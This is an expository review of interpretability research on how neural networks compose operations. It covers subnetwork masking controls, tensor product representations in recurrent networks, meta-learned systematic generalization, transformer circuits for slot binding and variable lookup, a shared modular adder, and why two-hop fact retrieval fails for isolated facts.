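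A simpler possibility is that the repeat and reverse circuits each include part of the full network's mechanism for echoing, and that their union includes enough of it to work. The full network must have such a mechanism, since it echoes with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues tentatively suggest a related explanation, that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards a region where the network performs an operation it has already learned. On either account, the union recovers an ability the full network already had. It would help to know how well the repeat circuit echoes when the same number of randomly chosen activations is added instead.

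Other unions make it harder to see the circuits as independent parts. The repeat circuit alone got 86 per cent of repeat commands right. The union of the repeat and swap circuits got none right, even though it kept every activation in the repeat circuit. But this union got 56 per cent of reverse commands right, more than either circuit alone.

The averages may explain part of this. A union fills its closed gates with averages from the first circuit's operation, so the union of swap and repeat used averages computed only from swap commands. Those averages could carry information about the operation. The repeat circuit may work only with averages from repeat commands, in which case part of what makes it repeat lies outside the activations that the mask kept.

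### Can a mask create the function it finds?

All these studies face the objection that a mask might create a subnetwork that the original network never used. A network with millions of weights has an enormous number of possible masks, and some may leave a subnetwork that performs a task by chance. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that networks with random, untrained weights recognized handwritten digits with 80 per cent accuracy after masking, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

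Later masks did better. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a mask on random weights can match a fully trained network. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), such a subnetwork matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Choosing a mask is therefore a form of learning, so finding a subnetwork that performs a step well does not prove that the original network performed that step.

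The risk depends on the task used to train the mask. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on part of the original training data, so the easiest way to succeed was to keep what the network already did. Mondorf and colleagues trained theirs to match the network's own outputs. The masks in the BERT-Small experiments were trained on a new task, which left more room for them to create something new. The original network had learned to treat a singular subject with a plural verb as odd, but the mask for the subject check had to make the network accept it.

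For this reason, Lepori and colleagues ran the same mask training on BERT-Small networks with random weights. They found subnetworks that handled subject sets better than verb sets, or the reverse. For antecedents, these scored about as well as the subnetworks from trained networks, so a good score alone is weak evidence.

The ablation results of trained and random networks differed significantly for all four steps. In the random networks, removing a subnetwork often left the rest better at the step the subnetwork was supposed to perform, the opposite of the predicted effect. The difference for the verb check doesn't show that the trained networks had a separate subnetwork for it. The random networks tended to score above zero after ablation, so even a score of zero in the trained networks could differ from theirs.

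The comparison somewhat favored the trained networks. For each trained network and each step, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and chose the one with the strongest predicted effect after ablation. They measured the final scores on separate examples, so the results do not simply reflect settings that happened to suit the test items. But they reused those settings for the random networks instead of searching again, which gave those networks less opportunity to show the effect. The experiment supports the claim that some mask separates the steps in a trained network, but it is weaker evidence that most reasonable masks would.

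As a different control, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to about half of a network's layers and left the rest unmasked. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers would probably not work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The one exception was a very large feed-forward network on the two sums, and a smaller version behaved like the other networks.

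Mondorf and colleagues tested their method on networks whose circuits they knew in advance. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap and converted them into transformer weights with a tool called TRACR. The masks recovered every neuron in these circuits. This shows that the method can find a circuit that exists, but the converted networks were tiny and contained little else. A network with 58 million trained weights gives a mask many more chances to find an accidental solution.

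Five masks trained for one operation with different random seeds selected exactly the same activations. This agreement does not rule out an accidental solution, because a method with little randomness could reach the same one every time. When the researchers used zeros instead of averages to replace the activations a mask left out, they found noticeably different circuits, even for operations where both versions were faithful.

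This can happen even if no mask creates a function, because a network may have several ways to perform the same step. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this in the networks that computed two sums. They removed the middle-layer weights that a mask had selected for one sum, but left the input and output layers intact. The networks still got about 90 per cent of both sums right. The selected weights had been enough to compute the sum, but other weights could compute it too.

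## Circuits that keep positions apart from the words that fill them

A mask shows which weights a network needs for a step, but not how the network represents the words the step works on. For a step to treat every word alike, the network must be able to represent a position the same way whatever word fills it.

A network with a separate unit for every colour in every place does not represent second place separately from the colour that fills it, because its units for second place have nothing in common. A network that adds the vectors for red and blue represents red the same way everywhere, but "red blue" and "blue red" give the same sum.

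The *binding problem* is how to keep track of which word fills which position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents Smolensky's tensor products as a principled solution.

### A two-word example

Smolensky's formula for "red blue" is S = red ⊗ first + blue ⊗ second. To see how it works with numbers, take these vectors:

- red = (5, 10) and blue = (10, 5)
- first = (0.6, 0.8) and second = (−0.8, 0.6)

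The two role vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives a small grid, and adding the two grids gives S:

```
red ⊗ first:      3    4
                  6    8

blue ⊗ second:   −8    6
                 −4    3

S:               −5   10
                  2   11
```

To find out which word is second, multiply each row of S by the vector for "second" and add up:

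- top row: (−5 × −0.8) + (10 × 0.6) = 10
- bottom row: (2 × −0.8) + (11 × 0.6) = 5

The result is (10, 5), the vector for "blue". Doing the same with the vector for "first" gives (5, 10), the vector for "red". Swapping the words changes the grid to 2 and 11 above −5 and 10, so the grid preserves their order.

None of the four numbers in S represents just one of the words. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that there are generally no separate "registers" for the roles, so a researcher who examines one unit at a time may see no sign of the structure. S is still easy to edit. Subtracting blue ⊗ second and adding the new colour ⊗ second replaces blue and leaves the first word unchanged.

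Exact recovery requires only that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be perpendicular. For example, if "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (1, 1), multiplying by (0, 1) recovers the second word, because (0, 1) gives 0 with "first" and 1 with "second". But the number of independent roles can't exceed the number of entries in a role vector, so longer commands need longer role vectors.

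### Fitting the formula to trained networks

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks learn something like Smolensky's scheme. They trained recurrent networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design similar to the LSTM, on sequences of up to six digits. Each network's encoder read the digits into a single vector, and its decoder wrote the answer from that vector.

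The researchers then tried to reproduce the encoder's vectors with the tensor product formula. They first guessed what the roles might be, such as positions counted from the left. Next, they fitted one vector for each digit, one for each role, and a linear transformation that converted the sum into a vector of the right size. Finally, they replaced the encoder with the fitted formula and ran the original decoder without further training. They called the share of correct answers the *substitution accuracy*.

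The table gives this accuracy in per cent for four tasks, averaged over five networks each. In the column for both directions, a digit's role combines its position from the left with its position from the right. In the last column, every digit has the same role, so the formula does not depend on their order.

| Task | Output for 4 3 6 5 1 3 | From the left | From the right | Both directions | No order |
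|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4 3 6 5 1 3 | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse | 3 1 5 6 3 4 | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Interleave | 4 3 3 1 6 5 | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| Sort | 1 3 3 4 5 6 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

For the first three tasks, the right roles reproduced the network's behaviour almost perfectly, and those roles suited the task. Interleaving takes digits alternately from the left and right ends, and roles based on only one direction were not enough. Sorting does not depend on the original order, and the networks had apparently discarded most of it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them.

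The network's design also mattered, mainly the decoder's. Networks whose decoder wrote digits according to a tree used roles based on positions in the tree. Networks whose decoder wrote from both ends at once did not fit any of the proposed roles. Among these, the networks whose encoder also read in both directions learned to copy only 83 per cent of sequences correctly, so they may not have learned to store order reliably, or they may have used roles that were not tested.

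### Learning the roles as well

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) removed the need to guess the roles with ROLE, a method that uses a second network to assign them. This network takes a command and gives each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, which it learns at the same time. Penalties during training push each mixture towards a single role and discourage two words from sharing one. These penalties apply only to ROLE, so they cannot have caused any structure in the network under study.

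They applied ROLE to a 100-unit GRU that they had trained on a random sample of SCAN commands. The GRU got 98.47 per cent of the remaining commands right. It had no attention, so its decoder could use only the encoder's final vector. When they replaced that vector with ROLE's approximation, the decoder still got 94.83 per cent of commands right. The best hand-specified role scheme, which defined a word's role by its two neighbours, reached only 44 per cent.

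Mixtures of roles would be less convincing as separate slots, so Soulos and colleagues also tested ROLE with exactly one role per word. Accuracy fell to 81.71 per cent when they imposed this restriction after training, but was 92.44 per cent when they kept those single roles and refitted the formula.

ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles as the main role for any word. The researchers studied its assignments and wrote 47 rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of commands. One role occurs only with "and", and another only in commands with "after", so their presence indicates to the decoder how many parts the output has and in which order to write them. Most other roles depend on position. For example, the last word before "after" always has role 8.

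To test single words, Soulos and colleagues edited the encoder's vector as described for "red blue". They started with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". For this command, the network outputs RTURN RTURN JUMP three times and then LTURN RUN twice. They subtracted the vector for "run" in role 11 and added the vector for "look" in the same role. The decoder then output LOOK in place of RUN and left the rest unchanged. Four more replacements in the same command, such as "walk" for "jump" and "around" for "opposite", also worked. They report high accuracy even for long series of such edits. They updated other words' roles when a replacement required it, and they did not replace "and" or "after", which affect too many roles at once.

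### How separate the slots are

These edits are much better evidence than a good fit alone, since they show that the decoder uses each word's contribution as the formula predicts. But they do not show that the network uses one representation of "jump" in every role.

The reason is the linear transformation at the end of the formula. SCAN has 13 words and ROLE used 16 roles, while its word vectors had 100 numbers and its role vectors 50. Because the vectors have more numbers than there are words or roles, the transformation can turn each pairing of word and role into any vector. The contribution of "jump" in role 10 need not resemble that of "jump" in role 11. A network with unrelated units for John as lover and John as loved, like the one Fodor and Pylyshyn described, could therefore pass the same tests. A stricter test would leave some pairings out of the fit and try to predict their contributions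 from the others. McCoy and colleagues tried omitting the transformation from their version and found that it was necessary for the fit.

The results do show that the encoding is close to a sum of separate parts, one for each word in its role. A GRU applies nonlinear operations at every step, so it could instead have stored each command as an indivisible whole.

The roles themselves also depend partly on content. When "jump opposite right thrice" follows "after", "jump" has role 10. Replacing "thrice" with "twice" changes the role of "jump" to 17, although its position is the same. But none of the 47 rules mentions a particular action such as "jump" or "walk", so all the actions receive roles in the same way. Soulos and colleagues suggest that complicated rules like these may explain why similar networks fail on combinations withheld from training, but they did not test this by comparing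 networks that generalize well with ones that don't.

Both groups also analysed four existing networks that turn English sentences into vectors, and found much less structure. For most of these networks, a formula that ignored word order fitted nearly as well as one with roles. But McCoy and colleagues found some sensitivity to order with equations such as:

I see now − I see = you know now − you know

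If roles count positions from the left, both sides of the equation reduce to "now" in third place. If they count from the right, adding "now" changes every other word's role, and the equation fails. In tests of this kind, the sentence vectors matched a representation with roles better than they matched an unordered collection of words. The researchers suggest that the networks stored mostly the words, plus incomplete information about structure, perhaps because their training tasks rarely depended on word order.

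### Training with changing word meanings

If networks separate positions from words only when a task requires it, one way to encourage the separation is to keep changing what the words mean. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with a method called *meta-learning for compositionality*. They divided training into episodes, each with its own small invented language. In each episode, the network reads some examples from the language and then must interpret new commands in it.

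In one such language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words are functions:

- "dax fep" gives red red red
- "wif blicket dax" gives green red green
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue red

The network has to infer from examples like these that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue green red green. In another episode, "dax" may be a different colour or a function. The weights can't store a fixed meaning for "dax", so the network has to get its meaning from the examples each time.

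Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes. They then gave the network and 25 people the same 14 examples and ten new commands from a language that did not occur in training. People sometimes broke the rules by writing one colour for each word, as if a function word were another colour word, or by keeping the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them. The researchers put such errors into the network's training answers about as often as people made them.

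| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers with outputs longer than in the examples (%) | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that wrote one colour per word (%) | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order (%) | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The similar overall scores are not very surprising, since training included human-like errors at human-like rates. The network's ability to follow the rules is more informative. The overall scores come from answers sampled according to the network's probabilities. When the researchers instead took its most probable answers, the most systematic of ten training runs got every command right.

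Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by reassigning the meanings of words from one episode to the next. On the test in which "jump" appears only by itself in training, an ordinary transformer got 99.27 per cent of commands wrong and the meta-trained one got 0.22 per cent wrong. On the lexical cases in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. But the meta-trained networks got everything wrong on the SCAN length test and on the three structural cases in COGS.

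Shuffling the words trains a network on new meanings but not on longer outputs or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles those in training, even if its commands differ from the examples it contains. The networks' success with longer outputs in the invented languages fits this conclusion, since the training episodes for those languages presumably included more practice with them.

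Lake and Baroni present their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but others dispute this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) finds that the trained network still fails to compose reliably in several examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures too, and argues that the method is extremely sensitive to details of the training episodes. It also objects that Lake and Baroni studied only behaviour and do not explain why a network behaves systematically when it does. Explaining that requires looking inside the network.

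### Unbind, rebind and produce

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, reverse-engineered a smaller transformer that they had trained on a simpler version of the task. Its encoder and decoder have two layers each, with eight attention heads of each kind per layer. After training on 10,000 episodes, the transformer reached 94 per cent accuracy on 2,000 held-out ones. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports 98 per cent for a network of the same size.

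Each episode defines some letters as colours and others as functions. A shortened episode looks like this:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The question comes first, followed by the information needed to answer it. In "B S D", B is in slot 1, the function symbol S is in slot 2 and D is in slot 3. The output is pink blue pink, so it takes the colour from slot 3, then slot 1, then slot 3 again. Applying the same pattern to "A S B" gives blue red blue. Tang and colleagues describe the network's procedure in three steps.

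The first step, *unbind*, turns the colours in the function's example into slots. At each pink in "pink blue pink", one attention head attends to D and copies its position in the prompt, and another does the same with S, the function symbol. In the shortened episode, B is the 17th token, S the 18th and D the 19th. B comes immediately before S, so it is in slot 1, and D comes immediately after S, so it is in slot 3. These offsets from S would be the same wherever the example appeared in the prompt. Tang and colleagues infer that the network compares the positions, because the slot information depends on both heads.

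In the second step, *rebind*, the network attaches the slots to the new words. At the B in "B=blue", an attention head finds the B in the question and copies its slot number, 3. Another head then copies this number to "blue". In the same way, "red" receives slot 1 from A. The vector at "blue" now contains both the colour and the slot it fills in the question.

The decoder carries out the third step, *produce*. To write the first colour, one head attends to the first colour in the function's example, pink, and retrieves its slot number, 3. An output head then attends to the colour that received slot 3 from the question, "blue", and copies it to the output. For the second colour, the retrieved slot is 1, which leads to "red", and for the third it is 3 again, which leads to "blue".

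Like an induction head, this output head matches one piece of information and copies another, but it matches slots rather than tokens. The colours in the function's example affect the answer only by identifying slots. Tang and colleagues compare this with the separation of roles and fillers in symbolic theories.

The network can keep the pairs apart without a tensor product because it is a transformer, with a separate vector for each token. It can add "slot 3" to the vector at "blue" and "slot 1" to the vector at "red". The GRU that Soulos and colleagues studied, by contrast, has to put a whole command into one vector.

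### Removing heads and moving positions

Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For the first three colours of an answer, the main output head gave most of its attention to the correct next colour more than 90 per cent of the time. Two similar heads partly took over for later colours.

The researchers used two kinds of ablation to find out which earlier heads supplied the slot information. In one, they replaced the output of every head but one with its average. This works even when several heads supply the same information and removing any one of them would make little difference. In the other, they removed only one head, which works when a later head needs several pieces of information at once.

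When the researchers removed the head that finds B in the question, along with another head that does much the same, the question's slots disappeared from later heads' outputs. For the slots in the function's example, the heads that find D and S were enough without any other encoder heads, and removing either one disrupted the slot information. This supports the idea that the network compares two positions, though it doesn't show exactly how.

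The most direct test was to give the network false position information. In "A S B", the researchers swapped the positions of A and B where the encoder first copies them from the question, and left the information about the function unchanged. If the output head selects colours by slot, it should then attend to "blue" where it had attended to "red". Its attention shifted as predicted, while shuffling the positions at random had no such systematic effect.

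The effect on the answers was weaker. The scores of the originally correct colours fell and those of the exchanged colours rose, but accuracy only dropped from 94 to 76 per cent. The network must therefore have other ways to reach the right answer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to redundant heads, and removing any single head did not significantly reduce performance. They describe a minimal circuit that can account for the behaviour but does not include everything the network uses. They also left the feed-forward layers out of the analysis.

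They found a similar circuit in a second network, with three layers in each half and four heads per layer. They trained it on functions with up to five arguments and outputs of up to 16 colours, and it reached 96 per cent. It had all the important heads, except that one head performed two steps that separate heads perform in the first network. Both steps match colours with letters, one to find slots in the function's example and the other to attach slots from the question. That head is a good candidate for a subroutine because it performs the same operation in both steps.

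### What the circuit can and cannot generalize to

The held-out episodes test a mild kind of novelty. Nine letters and six colours allow only 54 pairings of a letter with a colour, and 10,000 training episodes must have covered them many times. A function of two arguments with an output of two to five colours can also follow at most 60 patterns. Only the combination of definitions was new in the test episodes, so the 94 per cent does not show what the network would do with a letter or colour it had never seen.

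A network could memorize 60 patterns and recognize which one an example illustrates. To check for this, Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the pattern from the network's internal vectors at every position in the prompt. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result fits the circuit, in which a pattern like 3, 1, 3 is spread over several tokens and need not exist as a single vector, but it does not rule out that the network encodes the pattern in a more complicated way.

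The circuit depends on the function symbol's position. When the researchers changed "A S B" to "S A B", performance fell to chance. The function symbol was always the second token in training, and the network had not learned to recognize it anywhere else. So a circuit can be largely independent of which letters and colours fill the slots and still depend completely on the order of the slots.

It also can only rearrange and repeat colours already in the prompt. It could not turn Monday into Tuesday, for example, because that requires stored knowledge of the answer. Tang and colleagues expect larger models to contain both kinds of mechanism.

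Other tasks with changing meanings can lead to different mechanisms. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which the element each token stood for changed from one sequence to the next. The elements belonged to mathematical groups, which are sets with one operation for combining any two members. The networks reached almost perfect accuracy and also handled groups absent from training. One mechanism copied the answer from a fact with the same two elements in the opposite order. Another recognized the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, and a third used group membership to rule out answers. These mechanisms cannot rely on fixed token meanings either, but they use properties of groups that have no counterpart in Tang and colleagues' task.

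The circuit also leaves part of Lake and Baroni's result unexplained. Their languages included commands such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", in which the output of one function becomes the input of another. Each question that Tang and colleagues analysed contains only one function, so the circuit never has to pass a result to a second one.

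## Variable lookup, addition and whether one module serves several tasks

Many tasks, unlike the questions Tang and colleagues analysed, require a network to use the result of one step in the next, and some need the same operation twice. To work out when Barack's wife was born, for example, a network has to look up who she is and then look up her birth date. It could use one lookup mechanism for both or learn a separate one for each.

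### Following a chain of variables

Wu and colleagues trained their transformer on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last line asks for a variable's value. A shortened program looks like this:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, from z to q, q to b, and b to 8. The other line is a distractor. The full programs need up to four steps and contain chains of distractors, some of which branch off the chain that leads to the answer. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) had used similar chains, in which a variable could be plus or minus another variable.

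In early experiments with simpler programs, networks learned shortcuts, such as answering with the number from the longest chain. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues generated programs with several long chains and balanced the number of questions that needed one, two, three or four steps.

The network still learned a shortcut before it reached a general solution. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 per cent right. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this phase, the network mostly answered with the number on the first line, or with the number on the second line if there was one. This often worked because long chains tend to start early in the program. Later in training, accuracy rose sharply again and ended above 99.9 per cent. Runs from six random seeds all went through these three phases.

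To find out how the final network follows a chain, the researchers used activation patching. At one layer and position at a time, they replaced the network's vector with the one it produced on a program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, for example 5 instead of 8.

In the example above, the value starts at the "8" in the first line. Attention heads in the middle layers copy it to the "b" in "q = b", and then to the "q" in "z = q". Finally, it reaches the question, where heads in a late layer move it to the colon and the network writes the answer. The residual stream therefore works like a computer's memory, with the variable's name as the address used to find the stored value.

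The researchers also found that one small set of directions in the residual stream encodes the number and a separate set encodes the variable's name. Swapping activations between two programs along only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of cases, and along only the name directions in 87 per cent. In Smolensky's terms, they could change the filler (the number) without changing the role (the name).

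One attention head helped with both the second and the third step of a chain, which makes it a good candidate for a subroutine. However, the first step relied mainly on other heads, in earlier layers, so the network seems to have learned parts of the lookup more than once. The account is also less complete for four-step programs, which had the longest chains, because the researchers could no longer detect the value after its second position.

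Linear classifiers could recover at most 31 per cent of the variables' values from the network's vectors at the ends of lines. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the variables it needs. But the question comes last, and earlier positions in this kind of transformer cannot receive information from later ones. The network therefore has to work out the value of "b" in "q = b" before the question specifies a variable. It may track many variables but store each value on its own line, so that no single vector contains them all.

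### The shortcut that remained

The network kept using the first-line shortcut after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer to a question with several steps is on the first line, an early layer copies it directly to the end of the program, without following the chain. Patching the vector there changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of cases throughout training. The general mechanism overrides this shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The second-line shortcut mattered only early in training.

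This difference is not visible in the near-perfect test score, but it appeared when the researchers tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The network had a general mechanism that could have answered these questions, but it still relied on a shortcut fitted to the length of its training programs.

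The network also did well on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines. This is surprising, because the traced mechanism uses about one layer per step and the network has only 12 layers. It may have done well partly because these questions are easier to guess. If the programs had the usual 16 lines, a 13-step chain would take up 13 of them, leaving at most three that could contain a different number.

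In another experiment, the researchers withheld 10 per cent of the variable-number pairings from training. The network did about as well as one trained on all of them. A network with a separate lookup rule for each letter could also pass this test, so the patching results are better evidence of a general procedure.

### One adder for numbers and variables

Following a chain repeats one operation, whereas *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines variable lookup with addition. Its transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and a feed-forward layer only after the second head. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means that counting starts again from 0 after 58, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Each number can appear directly or as one of 12 variables. If b is 17, for instance, then b + 19 gives 36.

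The researchers withheld about 30 per cent of the 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers from training. If they withheld 1 + 3, the network never saw that sum, even with a variable in place of the 1 or the 3. During training, they also kept some variables out of the first position in the sum and others out of the second. The network might train on "14 + b", for example, and then be tested on "b + 14".

It got 99.4 per cent of the withheld pairs and 99.6 per cent of the withheld positions right. The second test is harder, and is the kind that Lake and Baroni's network failed with "jump".

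The network reads the example as "b 17 + b 19 =", with padding in random places, and solves it as follows:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the name "b" to the position of the 17. It also copies "b" and "19" from the sum to the equals sign.
2. In the second layer, the head at the equals sign finds the 17, because its position contains the same name, and also attends to the 19.
3. The head adds its transformed vectors for 17 and 19 together, and the feed-forward layer turns the result into 36.

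The lookup is a modified induction head, which passes the number it retrieves to the adder instead of predicting it as the next token.

If the same adder handles numbers and variables, its input should not depend on how the numbers were given. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that enter the feed-forward layer. These were nearly identical for two problems with the same numbers, whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables, and much less similar when the numbers differed. This is strong evidence for a shared adder, because a feed-forward layer always performs the same computation on the same vector.

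They also tested the adder without the rest of the network. They transformed the vectors for two numbers as the second attention head would, added them together and fed the result directly into the feed-forward layer. This isolated circuit got 99.94 per cent of all pairs right and failed on two. The test avoids the objection that subnetwork masks can create a function by selecting weights, because the researchers left the trained weights unchanged and chose only the input.

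The adder is also more than a table of sums. On a clock, adding hours means adding angles, and the network treats its numbers like the hours of a 59-hour clock. For two numbers *n* and *m*, the input to a neuron in the feed-forward layer closely matches the sum of two waves:

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

Here *k* determines how many times the wave repeats between 0 and 58, and α and β shift the waves. In the idealized version that the researchers analyse mathematically, each neuron squares its input, which is a sum of two waves. The square includes the product of the two waves, which depends on *n* + *m*. When the network combines all the neurons, the correct sum gets a score of 2, 2*n* and 2*m* each get 1, and every other number gets 0. If *n* is 17 and *m* is 19, then 36 scores 2, while 34 and 38 each score 1.

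This explains how the network can add pairs it has never seen. It still has to learn each number's position on the clock, so it would not be able to add a 60th symbol that never appeared in training.

### Why the network shared its adder

The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained on two sums learned addition twice. One likely reason they differ from the network that Exoo and colleagues trained is that their two sums had separate inputs and outputs. Exoo and colleagues' network produces every answer at the equals sign and has only one feed-forward layer, so any number the attention head retrieves goes through the same weights. This makes it much easier to share addition between tasks, but does not guarantee that the network will learn to look up the right number.

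The order of learning may also have helped. The network first learned to add numbers that appeared directly. It suddenly began to use variables well only after about 5,300 training steps. By then, it had a working adder that could help it learn lookup. Suppose b is 17 and the correct answer to b + 19 is 36. The existing adder can produce 36 only if it receives 17, so training strengthens the attention to 17. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model with the adder already in place, the first training step on such problems mainly strengthens the match between two copies of the same variable name.

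After 30,000 training steps, the network could add pairs of numbers withheld from training only if the training data included at least about a quarter of all pairs. To handle problems with two variables, it needed roughly one such problem for every five without variables. So learning to add numbers was not enough, and the network still needed many examples to learn how to pass the values of variables to its adder.

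The detailed analysis of the mechanism covers one training run. A second run had the same sudden improvements, but at different times. In both runs, the network was slow to learn one variable in a withheld position, though a different one each time. This suggests that even a network that ends up with a general lookup procedure may learn parts of it one variable at a time. Exoo and colleagues report that the attention patterns were the same from other random starts, and they expect the mechanism to be the same too.

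### Facts that work only in the first step

A shared module is less useful if a network cannot send it the result of an earlier step. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this problem with questions that combine two facts. For example, a network has to use "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to complete "Barack's wife was born in" with the year, without writing "Michelle" first. The facts in the study used arbitrary symbols instead of names.

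The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 facts about each of 2,000 people or things. Every fact appeared on its own, and 95 per cent also appeared in two-step questions. The other 5 per cent are called *isolated facts* here. The network had to answer new two-step questions, some combining two isolated facts and others combining two facts that were not isolated.

The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never got more than 9.2 per cent of the new questions about ordinary facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right, another example of grokking. It had still not learned to combine isolated facts after two million steps.

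Wang and colleagues traced the reason by replacing internal vectors and using the network's output weights to read which symbol a vector represents. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and produce a vector for Michelle, which the upper layers use to look up her year of birth. For isolated facts, the lower layers still found the right intermediate person, but the upper layers could not complete the second step.

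Each layer has its own weights. The lower layers store the fact that Michelle was born in 1964 because the network uses it there to answer the direct question about Michelle. But the network identifies Barack's wife as Michelle only after those layers, so it needs a second copy of the fact in the upper layers. Training creates that copy only if the fact appears as the second step of a training question. Both sets of layers contain the lookup procedure, but neither can use the facts stored in the other.

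A comparison task supports this explanation. The same kind of transformer learned people's ages and had to say which of two people was older. This also requires two facts, but the network can look up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers. It succeeded on this task with isolated facts too. The difficulty therefore lies in using the result of one lookup as the input to another, rather than in combining two facts in general.

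Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the two steps more precisely. With enough training, their network could use an isolated fact in the first step if the second fact was an ordinary one, but it consistently failed when the isolated fact came second. When they used some facts in the first step but never in the second during training, the network failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) also found that a network could not use a fact learned from a direct question in a two-step question unless training included that fact in the right position.

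Ye and colleagues took the vector for the intermediate person in one question and inserted it into another question. The network often answered the second question as if it were about the inserted person. For example, if the vector for Michelle came from a question about her birth and was inserted into one about someone's employer, the network would give Michelle's employer. So the first step represents a person in a form that the second step can use in different questions, but only for facts that the second step has learned.

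### Making the second step work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, add a reason why direct questions do not teach the upper layers to look facts up. When the network answers a direct question about Michelle, the lower layers have already retrieved 1964, so the upper layers only have to pass it on. As evidence, they report that a linear transformation of the vector in the middle of the network predicted the final vector almost perfectly for direct questions, but much less well for two-step questions.

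One remedy is to run the same four layers twice, so that the lower and upper halves of the network share weights. Wang and colleagues had found that this let the network combine isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on two network designs and on English questions built from a database of facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with shared weights.

| Network and data | Isolated fact first | Isolated fact second | Both isolated |
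|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, English | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, English | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Sharing weights makes the same facts available in both steps, but the first step's result must also be in a format the second step can use. In an ordinary network, the vector for an intermediate person had a cosine similarity near zero with the vector the first layer computes from that person's name. In the network with shared weights, the cosine was 0.81. The failed *CTL++* network lacked such a shared format.

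The scores in the last column are far from perfect, so the same weights do not always produce a fully reusable lookup. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise reports that transformers with shared weights may not apply what they have learned to new facts, even after grokking. It also found that grokking and a general circuit can each occur without the other.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the separate weights but changed the training data. They showed each individual fact a second time with a placeholder in front. This moved "Michelle was born in 1964" one place to the right, so that "was born in" stood where it would in a two-step question. Their network then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly on a small dataset with 200 people or things. On a dataset as large as the one Wang and colleagues used, it improved but had not reached full accuracy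 when training ended.

The network could combine isolated facts only if both ordinary and isolated facts appeared in the shifted form. It failed when only the isolated facts did. It also failed on every kind of new two-step question when training included no two-step examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ordinary facts connect the shifted form with the two-step questions, and that the network can then use this connection for the isolated facts.

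They conclude that the failure is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. The scores seem to support this, but they do not show whether the network reuses its lookup. The shifted facts may have led it to store a second copy of every fact in the upper layers. To check this, one could change a fact's stored copy in the lower layers and test whether the answer to a two-step question changes.

Storing facts separately for each step takes more training data and more layers as chains get longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers grew linearly. Training on shorter chains first reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

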